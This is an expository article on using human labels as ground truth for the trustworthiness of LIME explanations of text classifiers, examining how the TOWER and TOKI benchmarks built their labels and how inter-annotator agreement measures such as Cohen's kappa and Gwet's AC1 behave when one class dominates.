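# Human labels as ground truth for the trustworthiness of explanations: agreement, majority votes and annotators who know the tool

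## What the annotators judge and why a tool needs their labels

A text classifier sorts texts into classes, such as positive and negative product reviews. Developers usually judge it by its accuracy, the share of texts in a held-out test set that it sorts correctly. But a classifier can be accurate on that set because it relies on regularities that happen to hold in the data its developers collected and that fail elsewhere. Trustworthiness testing is meant to detect this fault by examining the reasons behind correct predictions. For a long time only human readers did this work, but since 2024 at least two tools have done it automatically. To test such a tool, its makers ask people to label a sample of predictions as trustworthy or untrustworthy, then score the tool against those labels as ground truth, meaning the correct answers. The score can be no more reliable than the labels, so it matters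 what the people judged and under what conditions.

### A classifier that is right for the wrong reasons

In the best-known example, from *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) trained a support vector machine, a common type of classifier, to distinguish messages in a Christianity newsgroup from those in an atheism newsgroup. It classified 94% of the held-out messages correctly. But the words that weighed most in one of its predictions included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have no connection to either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class, so the word was an excellent clue within this collection. Removing the message headers did not solve the problem, because the classifier then used the names of frequent posters.

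To test the classifier outside the collection, they gathered 819 web pages for each class. It got 57.3% of them right, where guessing would give about 50%. A second version, trained after removing many of the misleading words, reached 69.0% on the web pages but only 88.6% on the original test set, so choosing by test accuracy would have meant picking the classifier that did worse on the web pages. Crowdworkers with a basic knowledge of religion and no expertise in machine learning were good at picking the better one after seeing at most six influential words for each of at most six messages. This suggests that lay readers can use short word lists to notice a problem that test accuracy doesn't reveal, although comparing two classifiers is probably easier than judging a single prediction.

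Newer classifiers have the same fault. In *Automated Trustworthiness Oracle Generation for Machine Learning Text Classifiers*, Nguyen Tung, Cho and colleagues (2024) describe one built on the language model BERT that correctly and confidently classified an Amazon review as negative, mainly because of the words "back", "the", "anything" and "through". Without some of these words, it classified the review as positive. When they added "back", "through" and "anything" to a positive review without changing its meaning, the prediction changed to negative.

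### What an explanation looks like

The word lists in these examples come from LIME, the method that Ribeiro and his co-authors introduced with the newsgroup case. LIME takes the text in question, makes many copies with randomly chosen words missing, and runs the classifier on every copy. It then fits a simple linear model that estimates the classifier's output from nothing more than which words are still there. Write f(z) for the probability that the classifier gives to the class on an altered copy z, g(z′) for the simple model's estimate from the words left in that copy, and π(z) for the closeness of the copy to the original text. LIME looks for the g that makes

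Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

small, under a limit on how many words may carry a weight. Copies close to the original count for more, so the fit describes the classifier's behaviour around this one text and makes no claim about other texts. The weights in g are the importance scores. A positive score means that the word pushed the prediction towards the class, a negative score that it pushed away.

An explanation in this sense is a short list of words with their scores, often shown as a bar chart beside the text, with the words highlighted in a colour for each class. The reader judges whether each high-scoring word is a sensible reason for the prediction. If a model predicts flu from a patient's history, "sneeze" and "headache" are easy to accept. Ribeiro and colleagues rely on the reader's prior knowledge of the subject, so readers with different knowledge may judge the same list differently.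 Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, points out that a list with one score per word cannot show how words interact. Readers cannot make up for this limit.

### Trust, trustworthiness and two stand-ins

*On the Relation of Trust and Explainability* (Kästner, Langer and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes trust from trustworthiness, which everyday speech conflates. Trust is a person's attitude towards a system, while trustworthiness is a property of the system. A judge may greatly trust software that assesses defendants even though the software is racist, and an elderly driver may distrust a navigation system that she knows is reliable.

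Kästner and colleagues define a system as trustworthy to a person in a given context if and only if (a) it works properly in that context, and (b) the person would be justified in believing this if she came to believe it. Condition (b) makes trustworthiness relative to the person. A new system for detecting cancer might be trustworthy to the engineer who understands it in detail but not to an oncologist who has no insight into it. Accurate explanations can help meet condition (b) by giving a person the understanding that justifies her belief. Kästner and colleagues deliberately leave "works properly" vague, and they regard how to measure trustworthiness reliably as an open question.

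The two automatic tools are TOWER and its successor, TOKI. *Automated Trustworthiness Testing for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Cho, Cousins-Baxter and colleagues, 2024) presents TOWER as the first tool of its kind. TOKI comes from the same July 2025 paper as the Amazon example. Both papers adopt the definition by Kästner and colleagues and then narrow it. In the TOKI paper, a prediction is trustworthy if it is correct and the reasoning behind it is plausible. This applies the term to a single prediction rather than a whole system, and Nguyen Tung and colleagues warn that a model with mostly trustworthy predictions need not be trustworthy as a whole.

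The narrowing also brings in plausibility, which is easy to confuse with faithfulness. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. An explanation can have either without the other. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) notes that an explanation may convince people whether or not the model was correct or the explanation was faithful.

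The argument in Kästner and colleagues requires accurate, or faithful, explanations, but a person can judge only plausibility from a list of words. Jacovi and Goldberg explain that if people understood the model well enough to check an explanation's faithfulness, they would not need the explanation. Cho and colleagues therefore explicitly use plausibility as a proxy for trustworthiness and assume that LIME's output is faithful. This is a significant assumption, because *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) had already found several sources of uncertainty in how LIME produces its explanations.

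Neither tool can directly judge whether an explanation is convincing, so both use a further stand-in and treat an explanation as plausible if its words are related in meaning to the predicted class. Human labels can show how well this relatedness indicates plausibility, but not how well plausibility indicates trustworthiness, because the annotators see only the word lists given to the tools.

### The oracle and its restriction to correct predictions

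In software testing, an oracle is whatever determines whether a program's output is correct. A trustworthiness oracle does the same for the reasons behind a prediction. Cho and colleagues define it as a function that returns true if the explanation is plausible, and therefore the prediction is trustworthy, and returns false otherwise. Either a person or a program can be the oracle, and in most earlier studies it was a person.

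Both papers consider only correct predictions. An incorrect prediction fails the definition whatever its explanation looks like, so the oracle doesn't need to judge it. Nguyen Tung and colleagues add that when the answer is wrong, it is more important to investigate the error. The oracle therefore only has to decide whether the classifier was correct because of related words or unrelated ones. The restriction to correct predictions is easy to apply to test data with known classes. It is harder in live use, for which the TOKI paper also recommends the tool, because nobody yet knows which predictions are correct.

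### How the tools reach a verdict

TOWER (Trustworthiness Oracle through Word Embedding Relatedness) compares each word of the explanation with the name of the predicted class. It uses word embeddings, which represent words as vectors and place words from similar contexts close together. In one such embedding, "Post" scores 0.054 against "Christianity" and 0.065 against "Atheism", on a scale that usually runs from 0 to 1. TOWER takes LIME's list, drops the words with negative scores, and looks up the rest in five embeddings. Each embedding has its own threshold for calling two words related, which Cho and colleagues set using 64,000 word pairs, half synonyms and half random. A score too close to the threshold can count as undefined. TOWER combines the five results for each word and then combines the words, by averaging, by taking the most frequent result, or by a rule that requires only one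 related word. The verdict is trustworthy, untrustworthy or undefined.

TOKI (Trustworthiness Oracle through Keyword Identification) addresses a weakness in that comparison. Many relevant words are connected to a class only through another word. For example, "extension" does not seem close to "computer", but it is close to "file", and "file" is close to "computer". TOKI therefore builds a list of keywords for each class beforehand. It collects the influential words from training texts that the classifier sorted correctly, groups them by the similarity of their embeddings, and keeps the groups close to the class name. For a new prediction, it matches each word in the explanation to the most similar word in the collection, and counts the explanation word as related if the match is a keyword. Six embeddings vote on these decisions. TOKI then adds up the importance scores of the related and unrelated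 words separately. The verdict is trustworthy if the related sum is at least as large as the unrelated sum and untrustworthy otherwise, so it is never undefined.

TOWER and TOKI can give opposite verdicts on the same explanation. Suppose the explanation for "Christianity" gives "church" a weight of 0.10, "faith" 0.08 and "Posting" 0.40, and both tools count only the first two words as related. TOWER, set to take the most frequent result, returns trustworthy because two of the three words are related. TOKI returns untrustworthy because the related words' total weight, 0.18, is less than the 0.40 for "Posting". A human could reach either verdict, and a reader who knows one of the rules might simply apply it, so what the annotators knew about the tool is part of the evidence.

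### Why the scoring needs people

Nothing inside the classifier can show which verdict in the invented case is right, because an explanation is plausible only if people find it convincing. Ribeiro and colleagues did without human labels by simulating an oracle. They declared a random quarter of the words untrustworthy and counted a prediction as untrustworthy if removing those words changed it. This was good enough for comparing explanation methods, which was their purpose, but it could not test a tool like TOWER, whose task is to recognise untrustworthy words, because the words had been chosen at random.

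Cho and colleagues trained around 1,600 classifiers on data with different amounts of added noise, for example by appending the same random sentence to every text of a class. They assumed that more noise makes predictions less trustworthy, and out of 96 possible settings of TOWER they chose the one whose output fell most consistently as the noise rose. The idea looked promising by this measure, but the same setting did poorly against human labels. Only this comparison led them to conclude that noise may be a bad approximation of untrustworthiness.

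The classifier's own confidence can't replace human labels either. Nguyen Tung and colleagues found that between 2% and 29% of confident predictions, depending on the dataset, were untrustworthy by the human standard. Other measures of plausibility also depend on human judgment. *Towards Transparent AI* (Palikhe, Wang and colleagues, 2025) surveys several that score an explanation by how much it overlaps with the words human annotators marked as evidence.

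A mismatch between the tool's verdicts and the human labels counts against the tool only if the labels deserve more confidence. Cho and colleagues concede that people have biases and failings of their own when they label explanations. Apart from how they presented each case, they relied on four safeguards. First, two people labelled each case without conferring, so that their agreement carried some information. Second, where the two differed, a third person labelled the case and the majority label stood. Third, Cho and colleagues let the proportions of trustworthy and untrustworthy cases vary somewhat, because annotators who expect equal numbers may label towards that ratio. The fourth safeguard would normally be blinding, which keeps from annotators anything that could bias them, such as the tool's verdicts or its inner workings. But the annotators were three of the paper's own authors and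 knew how TOWER worked, so they were instead instructed to use only their human intuition and disregard what they knew of the tool.

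## How an explanation receives its label

TOWER's annotators read each text and guessed its class, then saw which words had influenced the classifier and judged the explanation. Nguyen Tung and colleagues followed nearly the same procedure for a small set of predictions when they tested TOKI. But they took most of their test cases from older studies in which people had done other tasks, such as guessing a classifier's output or marking words in a text, and converted those results into labels.

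### TOWER's procedure

Cho and colleagues took eight classifiers from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and datasets. One sorted newsgroup posts into 20 classes, another sorted tweets into six emotions, and three sorted reviews into positive and negative. The others classified news articles, texts from the online database DBpedia, and texts from Yahoo Answers. They chose these over the classifiers they had trained on noisy data because they wanted explanations like those a developer would see in practice. They ran each classifier on 1,000 texts, generated LIME explanations, and selected 501 cases for labelling, based partly on TOWER's verdicts.

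Each annotator first saw the text and the possible classes, and had to choose a class. The annotator then saw the explanation, which highlighted the ten words with the highest importance scores and showed those scores, and labelled it trustworthy, untrustworthy or undefined. If the annotator had chosen the wrong class, Cho and colleagues discarded the case without telling the annotator. Two people labelled each case, and a third joined if their answers differed. Cho and colleagues also discarded cases where all three gave different answers.

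Discarding cases after a wrong guess makes sense because words are plausible reasons only for a particular class. For example, "goalkeeper" is a good reason to file an article under sport but not under business. All the predictions in the set were correct, so an annotator who guessed correctly had the same class in mind as the classifier, while one who guessed wrongly might have judged the words against a class the classifier didn't predict.

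The answer "undefined" is harder to interpret. Cho and colleagues gave TOWER this third outcome because even people can be indecisive about an explanation. They also offered it to the annotators, but do not say when to use it. The answer could mean that half of the words were relevant, or that the annotator did not know the subject well enough to tell.

### Why the guess comes first

Cho and colleagues wanted the annotators to consider the whole text. Annotators who start with ten highlighted words can answer from those alone, but they have to read the text if they must classify it. Reading it matters for words whose meaning depends on the words around them. Suppose "great" is the most important word in a prediction that a review is negative. On its own it looks like an absurd reason, but an annotator who has read the review may know that it comes from "a great disappointment".

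For this step they cite *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?* by Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard (2023), who add that what counts as a good reason is sometimes subjective. Jakobsen and colleagues collected people's reasons for their answers in sentiment analysis and common-sense reasoning, and recorded which of six demographic groups each person belonged to. With such data, researchers can compare a model's reasoning with each group's. Having annotators guess first makes it more likely that they have read the text, but two or three annotators still don't represent readers who would have pointed to other words.

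Experimental evidence also suggests that people misread highlighted words. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed 50 crowdworkers 150 sentences from reviews, with each word coloured according to its supposed importance to a model. The crowdworkers rated the importance of one word per sentence on a scale from 1 to 7, which gave 7,500 ratings. Schuff and colleagues had assigned the colours at random, without using a model, to separate the effect of the colour from that of the word itself.

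The colours showed the crowdworkers how important each word was, but other features also affected their ratings, including the word's length, position, capitalisation and sentiment, and the length of the sentence. They rated short words lower and words with strongly positive or negative sentiment higher.

Schuff and colleagues suggest that some of these errors arise because people understand a model by analogy with their own minds, filling the gaps in an explanation with whatever reasoning seems plausible to them. A reader may therefore underestimate the influence of a punctuation mark even when the explanation shows that it was highly important. Heavy reliance on punctuation is a fault that an annotator should notice, but someone who discounts the punctuation mark and concentrates on the sensible words may label the prediction as trustworthy.

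Part of the distortion is easy to reduce. When Schuff and colleagues replaced the coloured text with bar charts, the length of a word no longer affected its rating. TOWER's annotators saw the importance scores as well as the highlighting, and the scores may have reduced the distortion in the same way.

Guessing first does less to limit the influence of the annotator's own beliefs and could even strengthen it. When she sees the explanation, she has already chosen a class and probably has some idea of which words point to it. She may then accept any list that contains those words and pay little attention to the rest. However, an annotator who saw the list first might adopt its reasons as her own, especially if the text was unclear, and would then have no independent standard to judge it by. This second danger seems more serious, which would favour guessing first. But neither Cho and colleagues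 nor Nguyen Tung and colleagues report a comparison sample labelled without guessing, so the size of either effect in these datasets is unknown.

### From 501 cases to 328

Of the 501 cases, Cho and colleagues discarded 139 because a participant had guessed the wrong class, 15 because the annotators did not agree on a label, and 19 by mistake. This left 328 cases, of which 293 (89%) were labelled trustworthy, 21 (6%) untrustworthy and 14 (4%) undefined.

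Wrong guesses removed 28% of the cases, far more than anything else. One wrong guess was enough to remove a case. If two people each guessed correctly 85% of the time, independently of each other, both would be right in only 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 72% of cases, almost exactly the share that passed this step. The number of removals therefore does not mean that the annotators were careless.

The loss probably fell more heavily on some datasets than on others. If the 501 cases came in roughly equal numbers from the eight datasets, each supplied about 63. The three review datasets, with two classes each, kept between 49 and 51 cases each, while the newsgroups, with 20 classes, kept 26 and the tweets kept 27. The number of classes doesn't fully explain the difference, because DBpedia has 14 and kept 43, though its classes may be easier to tell apart. Reviews ended up as 46% of the final set. They also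 supplied 14 of the 21 untrustworthy cases, so the set has only seven untrustworthy predictions about anything else.

A more serious problem is that the discarded cases probably differ from the rest in how trustworthy they are. In each of the 139, the classifier was right about a text that at least one person got wrong. Some of these texts may have been hard to classify, or their "correct" class may have been debatable, as when a post fits two newsgroups equally well. But the classifier may also have used a clue that a person would not think to use. For example, if a short newsgroup message mentions neither religion nor atheism, a person can only guess at its class, but a classifier that has learned to rely on the name of a frequent poster might get it right. Trustworthiness testing should detect this fault, but the procedure is likely to discard such a case before anyone can count it.

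Cho and colleagues do not report how the annotators labelled the explanations in the discarded cases, so the effect of discarding them can be bounded but not calculated. Adding the 139 discarded cases back to the 328 gives 467. The untrustworthy share of these would be between 4.5% (21 cases), if none of the 139 was untrustworthy, and 34% (160 cases), if all of them were. Neither extreme is likely, but only 21 of the 139 would need to be untrustworthy to double the original count.

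The figure of 89% trustworthy describes predictions about texts that people can classify easily, so a developer can't use it to estimate how often a classifier is right for bad reasons across all correct predictions. Discarding the 15 contested cases also makes the set easier, but by much less.

### TOKI's direct labels

For their own set, Nguyen Tung and colleagues sampled 1,000 predictions from six classifiers of reviews, news, tweets and Yahoo Answers. Three trained participants labelled the explanations, which each contained 5, 10 or 20 words. These participants, too, guessed the class before seeing the classifier's prediction with its LIME explanation.

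The main difference was that participants could choose only trustworthy or untrustworthy, so anyone who was unsure had to pick one. Three votes between two options always produce a majority, so no case drops out for lack of agreement. But the final label doesn't show how many participants were unsure.

Only 245 of the 1,000 predictions appear in the final table, 226 of them trustworthy (92%) and 19 untrustworthy (8%). Nguyen Tung and colleagues kept a prediction only if both the classifier and the annotators had named the correct class. They do not break down the other 755, so readers cannot tell how many were excluded because a classifier was wrong, how many because the annotators guessed wrong, or whether there were other reasons.

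The classifiers' published accuracies range from 75% to 96% and average 89%. If each classifier supplied about the same number of predictions, roughly 890 of the 1,000 were correct. The final 245 are 28% of those. If three annotators guessed independently and were all correct in only 28% of cases, each was correct about 65% of the time. A similar calculation gave 85% for TOWER. So either guessing was considerably harder for the TOKI participants, or some predictions are missing for another reason. In either case, the concern about easy texts applies more strongly here, because fewer than a quarter of the sampled predictions remained.

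Nguyen Tung and colleagues observed that participants often labelled a prediction as untrustworthy if unrelated words had much higher importance scores than the others. This suggests that people take the scores into account and don't merely count sensible words. TOKI uses a similar rule, which compares the total scores of related and unrelated words.

### The other 97% of TOKI's benchmark

Nguyen Tung and colleagues tested TOKI on 8,086 cases. The 245 direct labels make up about 3% of these, and the rest came from four existing collections of human judgements.

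| What people originally did | Trustworthy | Untrustworthy | Total | Share of all cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessed a classifier's output (movie reviews and newsgroups) | 311 | 47 | 358 | 4% |
| Rated explanations of bug-report predictions | 2,187 | 45 | 2,232 | 28% |
| Marked phrases in posts about mental health (CAMS) | 1,206 | 739 | 1,945 | 24% |
| Marked words in hate speech data (HateXplain) | 3,002 | 304 | 3,306 | 41% |
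| Labelled predictions as trustworthy or untrustworthy | 226 | 19 | 245 | 3% |
| All | 6,932 | 1,154 | 8,086 | 100% |

Nguyen Tung and colleagues acknowledge that the older studies did not directly label predictions as trustworthy, and they collected the 245 labels to reduce this weakness. Each older collection needed a rule for turning what people had done into one of the two labels. The rules rest on different assumptions, some of which are doubtful.

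### Guessing what the classifier will say

In *Comparing Automatic and Human Evaluation of Local Explanations for Text Classification*, Nguyen (2018; not Nguyen Tung) tested whether explanations help people predict a classifier's behaviour. Crowdworkers saw a movie review or newsgroup message with 10 or 20 words highlighted. They guessed the classifier's answer, whether or not it was correct, and rated their confidence on a five-point scale. In TOWER's procedure, the annotator instead guesses the class of the text before seeing any explanation.

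Five crowdworkers did each task, for $0.03 per judgement. The study checked the quality of their answers with a quiz they had to pass before they began and with test questions that had obvious answers, which made up one in five of the tasks they then received. Nguyen collected 8,100 judgements on the movie reviews and 7,200 on the newsgroups. The highlighted words were chosen by LIME, by two other explanation methods, or at random as a baseline.

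To convert these answers into labels, Nguyen Tung and colleagues first removed the cases in which the classifier was wrong. They counted a correct guess with high confidence (4 or 5) as a vote for trustworthy. They counted a correct guess with low confidence (1 or 2) or a wrong guess with high confidence as a vote for untrustworthy. The label with the most votes became the final one. The rule assigns no label to a guess with a confidence of 3 or to a wrong guess with low confidence. This may affect many answers, since most of the crowdworkers chose 3 or 4.

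The conversion assumes that people who correctly predict the output do so because the highlighted words are sensible reasons for it. Nguyen's results give strong reason to doubt this. When a classifier is correct, a person can usually predict its output by reading the text and ignoring the highlights. With ten randomly chosen words highlighted, crowdworkers still predicted the classifier's output for 65% of the positive reviews it had classified correctly. They did so for only 36% of the positive reviews it had classified as negative, presumably because many of them answered according to the review itself.

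The same problem is sharper in the newsgroups data, where real explanations were no more useful to the crowdworkers than random ones for correct predictions of one of the two classes. The crowdworkers guessed correctly 66% of the time from ten random words and 65% of the time from ten words chosen by word omission, a method that deletes each word in turn and measures how the prediction changes.

In another experiment, Nguyen replaced some of the ten highlighted words in movie reviews with random words. For correctly classified positive reviews, the share of correct guesses fell from 94% with the original ten words to 74% when eight of the ten were random. The fall shows that the crowdworkers used the highlights, but about three quarters of the guesses were still correct when most of the highlighted words were random. Any of those correct guesses made confidently would have counted as a vote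 for "trustworthy".

Nguyen concludes that the classifier's errors are the most revealing cases, because crowdworkers can't rely on intuition to judge them. But TOKI's benchmark contains only correct predictions, the cases this method handles worst.

A different design would have avoided much of the difficulty. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2019), in *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification*, included a task in which people saw only the pieces of text that an explanation method had selected and had to name the most likely class. They couldn't get the answer from the rest of the document, but they also lacked the context that TOWER's guess-first step is meant to provide.

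### Rating the explanations of bug reports

Software projects use an issue tracker to collect reports from users and developers, some describing bugs and others requesting new features or better documentation. *Studying the explanations for the automated prediction of bug and non-bug issues* (Ledel and Herbold, 2022) sets out a plan for examining a classifier that separates bug reports from the rest. Three people from the researchers' group would rate explanations by LIME and by SHAP, another method that scores parts of a text by their influence on the prediction. The sample contained 3,092 reports, a tenth of those from each project in an existing dataset.

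The raters would judge each explanation in four respects:

- **Related:** whether the important words have a clear relationship to the prediction.
- **Unambiguous:** whether the words have no mixed meanings, or all appear in their correct meaning.
- **Contextual:** whether the important words belong together.
- **Insightful:** whether the explanation offers insight into how the classifier works.

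Raters would score each description +1 if it applied, 0 if they were neutral, and −1 if it did not apply. These scores are more informative than a single answer of trustworthy or untrustworthy because they show what a rater found wrong with an explanation.

Ledel and Herbold planned several controls. They hid each report's true label (whether it really was a bug) so that raters would judge the explanation and not the prediction. A rater who knew that the classifier had made a mistake might judge its explanation more harshly. They also put the LIME and SHAP explanations side by side in random order and recorded the order to check whether it affected the ratings.

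They also recorded how many reports a rater had already seen. Standards can drift over thousands of cases, and this number would let them test whether early and late ratings differed. The precaution is reasonable, since Schuff and colleagues found that a sentence's place in the sequence affected how people read the highlights. TOWER's procedure could easily have included such a record, but Cho and colleagues mention none. All three raters would begin with a tutorial and a common definition of a bug, and each would rate every report so that Ledel and Herbold could measure how far the raters agreed.

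Ledel and Herbold expected a rater to need 5 to 10 minutes per report, or 258 to 515 hours in total (about 33 to 66 working days). At that pace, TOWER's 501 cases would have taken each annotator 42 to 84 hours, although they were probably quicker to judge because each had one explanation and one question, rather than two explanations with four questions each. The time required may help explain why Nguyen Tung and colleagues reused older data for most of their benchmark.

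According to the University of Passau's summary of the finished study, three authors rated explanations for 3,090 issue reports. Explanations for correctly identified bugs were not rated better than those for other correctly identified reports, although the three had expected them to be, because bugs have more in common with one another. SHAP did better than LIME because its explanations were less ambiguous and more contextual. The raters often had different perspectives, and the authors concluded that rating such explanations is highly subjective.

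Nguyen Tung and colleagues used only two of the four ratings, "related" and "unambiguous". They averaged the two for each rater and counted a positive average as a vote for trustworthy and a negative one as a vote for untrustworthy. The majority vote became the final label. Averaging the ratings assumes that clear wording can make up for a weak connection to the prediction. If a rater was neutral about whether the words were related (0) but found them unambiguous (+1), the average is 0.5 and the rater's vote counts as trustworthy.

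A worse problem is that an average of exactly zero produces neither label. Suppose a classifier identifies a report as a bug because of the words "Tuesday" and "regards". A rater would presumably give −1 for "related", but she might well give +1 for "unambiguous" because the words have clear meanings. The average is then zero, so her rating does not count as a vote for untrustworthy, although the prediction rests on plainly irrelevant words. A rating of −1 for "related" leads to a vote for untrustworthy only if the rater also gives less than +1 for "unambiguous".

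This may be one reason why only 45 of the 2,232 cases, or 2%, are labelled untrustworthy. Another may be that the classifier was good, and it isn't possible to tell from the data how much each contributed. The first reason may also help explain why the benchmark is so much smaller than the original study. With an accuracy of 94.5%, the classifier should have been correct on roughly 2,920 of the 3,090 reports, about 690 more than the benchmark contains, a difference that Nguyen Tung and colleagues do not explain.

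### Comparing the explanation with words that people marked

Two of the conversions, which together supply 65% of the benchmark, use data from people who did not judge explanations. CAMS is a collection of social media posts about mental health, sorted into classes such as "medication" and "jobs and careers". Its annotators highlighted the phrases that supported the chosen class. HateXplain is a hate speech detection dataset in which each word is labeled 1 if it belongs to the human explanation and 0 if it does not.

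Nguyen Tung and colleagues compared these words with the ten that contributed most to the classifier's prediction. If E is the set of words in the classifier's explanation and G the set of words that people marked, then

explanation precision = |E ∩ G| / |E|.

Precision is the number of words that appear in both sets divided by the number of words in the explanation. A correct prediction counted as trustworthy if the precision was at least 0.5.

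An invented post reads, "They cut my hours at the warehouse again and my boss laughed when I asked why. I lay awake until four." A classifier correctly assigns it to "jobs and careers", and its ten most important words are "boss", "hours", "warehouse", "cut", "my", "laughed", "asked", "again", "awake" and "four". If the human annotator marked only the phrase "cut my hours at the warehouse", four of the ten words ("hours", "warehouse", "cut" and "my") are in that phrase. The precision is then 4/10 = 0.4, so the prediction is untrustworthy.

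Most people would probably disagree, because "boss" is a good reason to connect the post with a job. If the annotator had also marked "my boss laughed", the words "boss" and "laughed" would count too. The precision would be 6/10 = 0.6 and the prediction would be labelled trustworthy, even though the classifier and its explanation are the same. The label depends on whether an annotator who wanted to justify the class stopped after one good phrase or looked for more.

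When an explanation contains ten different words and the annotator has marked fewer than five, the prediction is untrustworthy whatever the classifier did. If the annotator in the example had marked only "cut my hours", at most three of the ten words could match, and the precision could not exceed 0.3. Some of the 739 untrustworthy cases in CAMS, 38% of that set, may have arisen in this way, but the published totals do not show how many. Nguyen Tung and colleagues also do not explain why they chose a cut-off of 0.5. With a cut-off of 0.4, the prediction in the first version of the example would have been trustworthy.

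The conversion can also label a bad prediction trustworthy, because precision doesn't depend on the importance scores. Suppose that five of the ten words match the human marking and score 0.02 each, while "four", which doesn't match, scores 0.40. The precision is 0.5 and the label is trustworthy, even though the classifier relied mostly on an irrelevant word. If TOKI counted the five matching words as related and "four" as unrelated, it would compare 0.10 with at least 0.40 and return untrustworthy, which is a sensible answer, but the benchmark would count it as an error. The participants who labelled predictions directly would probably also have chosen untrustworthy, since they often objected to high scores on unrelated words.

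The formula rests on the assumption that a classifier's reasons are good only if they match the reasons a person gave. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni warn that such comparisons may be inappropriate. A mismatch can arise because the explanation method is poor, the model is inaccurate, or the model reasons differently from people. Nguyen Tung and colleagues excluded incorrect predictions, which partly addresses model inaccuracy. The other two possibilities remain, and a different reason need not be a bad one, as the "boss" example shows. People also differ from one another in the reasons they give, as Jakobsen and colleagues point out, so another annotator's marking could have produced a different label for the same prediction.

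The choice of method matters most for the untrustworthy cases. CAMS and HateXplain supply 1,043 (90%) of the 1,154 in the benchmark, and nobody looked at the explanation and rejected it in any of these cases. Another 19 come from the direct procedure, in which people looked at the explanation and rejected it.

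## Measuring agreement between independent annotators

TOWER's annotators labelled 21 explanations as untrustworthy, and TOKI's participants labelled 19 as untrustworthy. Researchers can check whether other people would have rejected the same explanations by having two or more annotators label the same cases separately and comparing their labels. The comparison is hard to interpret when nearly all the cases fall into one class, as they do in both sets.

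### What independence requires and what agreement can show

Annotators work independently if each labels a case without discussing it or seeing anyone else's label. They may share written instructions and practice examples, because these are part of the procedure being tested for repeatability. But once two annotators have discussed a case, one's label may partly copy the other's, so researchers should measure agreement on the labels given before any discussion. Cho and colleagues report that TOWER's first two annotators worked independently, while Nguyen Tung and colleagues do not say whether TOKI's participants did.

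High agreement means that another person with a similar background, given the same material and instructions, would probably choose the same label. The label can still be wrong, because people who work separately can make the same mistake. If readers tend to discount punctuation marks, as Schuff and colleagues suggest, two annotators may both overlook a classifier's reliance on an exclamation mark and agree on "trustworthy". Shared mistakes are more likely among people with a similar background, as TOWER's annotators had.

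If every case has one right answer, disagreement between two annotators limits how accurate they can be on average, because at least one of them is wrong whenever they differ. Two people who differ on 10 of 100 cases have made at least 10 errors between them, so their average accuracy can't exceed 95%. Agreement doesn't guarantee any minimum accuracy, since two people can agree on every case and be wrong about many of them.

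### The formulas and a worked example

Suppose that annotators A and B each label the same 100 predictions, with these results:

| | B: trustworthy | B: untrustworthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: trustworthy | 88 | 5 | 93 |
| A: untrustworthy | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Total | 93 | 7 | 100 |

Percentage agreement is the number of cases with matching labels divided by the number of all cases, here (88 + 2) / 100 = 90%. As Xie (2013) explains, some of these matches may be due to chance, because an annotator may have guessed. Most agreement coefficients therefore compare the observed agreement pₒ with the agreement pₑ that chance alone would produce:

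coefficient = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

The result is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement, and negative for agreement below chance. Cohen's kappa and Gwet's AC1 both have this form and differ only in how they estimate pₑ.

For Cohen's kappa, chance means that each annotator hands out labels at random but in the same proportions as before. If a(k) is the share of cases to which A gives label k, and b(k) the share to which B gives it, then

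pₑ = Σ a(k) · b(k).

In the example, both annotators call 93% of the cases trustworthy, so pₑ = 0.93 × 0.93 + 0.07 × 0.07 ≈ 0.87. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.87) / (1 − 0.87), or about 0.23.

AC1 comes from Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*. With q possible labels, and π(k) as the average of the two annotators' shares for label k, the formula is

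pₑ = Σ π(k) · (1 − π(k)) / (q − 1).

With two labels this reduces to 2π(1 − π), which is 2 × 0.93 × 0.07 ≈ 0.13 in the example. AC1 is then (0.90 − 0.13) / (1 − 0.13), or about 0.89. AC1 is based on the idea that annotators guess only on some cases, and probably less often when one label dominates. The formula sets the share of guesses at 4π(1 − π), here about 26%, and half of those guesses would match by chance.

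Neither coefficient shows how well the annotators agree about one particular class. For that, researchers can calculate specific agreement. If d is the number of cases that both annotators call untrustworthy, and s the number on which they differ, the specific agreement on "untrustworthy" is

2d / (2d + s).

In the example this is 4 / 14, or about 0.29. The two annotators used the label "untrustworthy" 14 times in all, and only four of those labels matched the other annotator's.

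For comparison, suppose that the annotators still differ on 10 cases, five each way, but agree on 45 trustworthy and 45 untrustworthy cases:

| Measure | 88 and 2 agreed cases | 45 and 45 agreed cases |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.23 | 0.80 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| Specific agreement on "trustworthy" | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Specific agreement on "untrustworthy" | 0.29 | 0.90 |

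### Which coefficient to trust when one class dominates

Kappa differs so much between the two sets because it compares the observed disagreements with the number expected by chance. In the balanced set, random labelling in the same proportions would produce 50 disagreements, and the annotators had only 10. In the skewed set, it would produce about 13, so 10 is hardly an improvement.

Feinstein and Cicchetti described this combination of high agreement and low kappa as a paradox in 1990. Gwet attributes it to how kappa estimates chance agreement and proposes AC1 as a more stable alternative. Xie compared the two coefficients on binary labels from two raters and also prefers AC1. This preference is appealing because people who read 100 explanations and match on 90 of them were presumably not labelling at random, yet a kappa of 0.23 makes their labels seem nearly random.

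But the low kappa also contains information that can be missing from AC1. If two annotators read nothing and each called a random 93% of the cases trustworthy, they would agree on 87% of the cases on average. Their kappa would be about 0, which is correct for agreement by chance, but their AC1 would be about 0.85, only slightly below the 0.89 in the example. A high AC1 in a skewed set therefore doesn't show that the annotators looked at the explanations.

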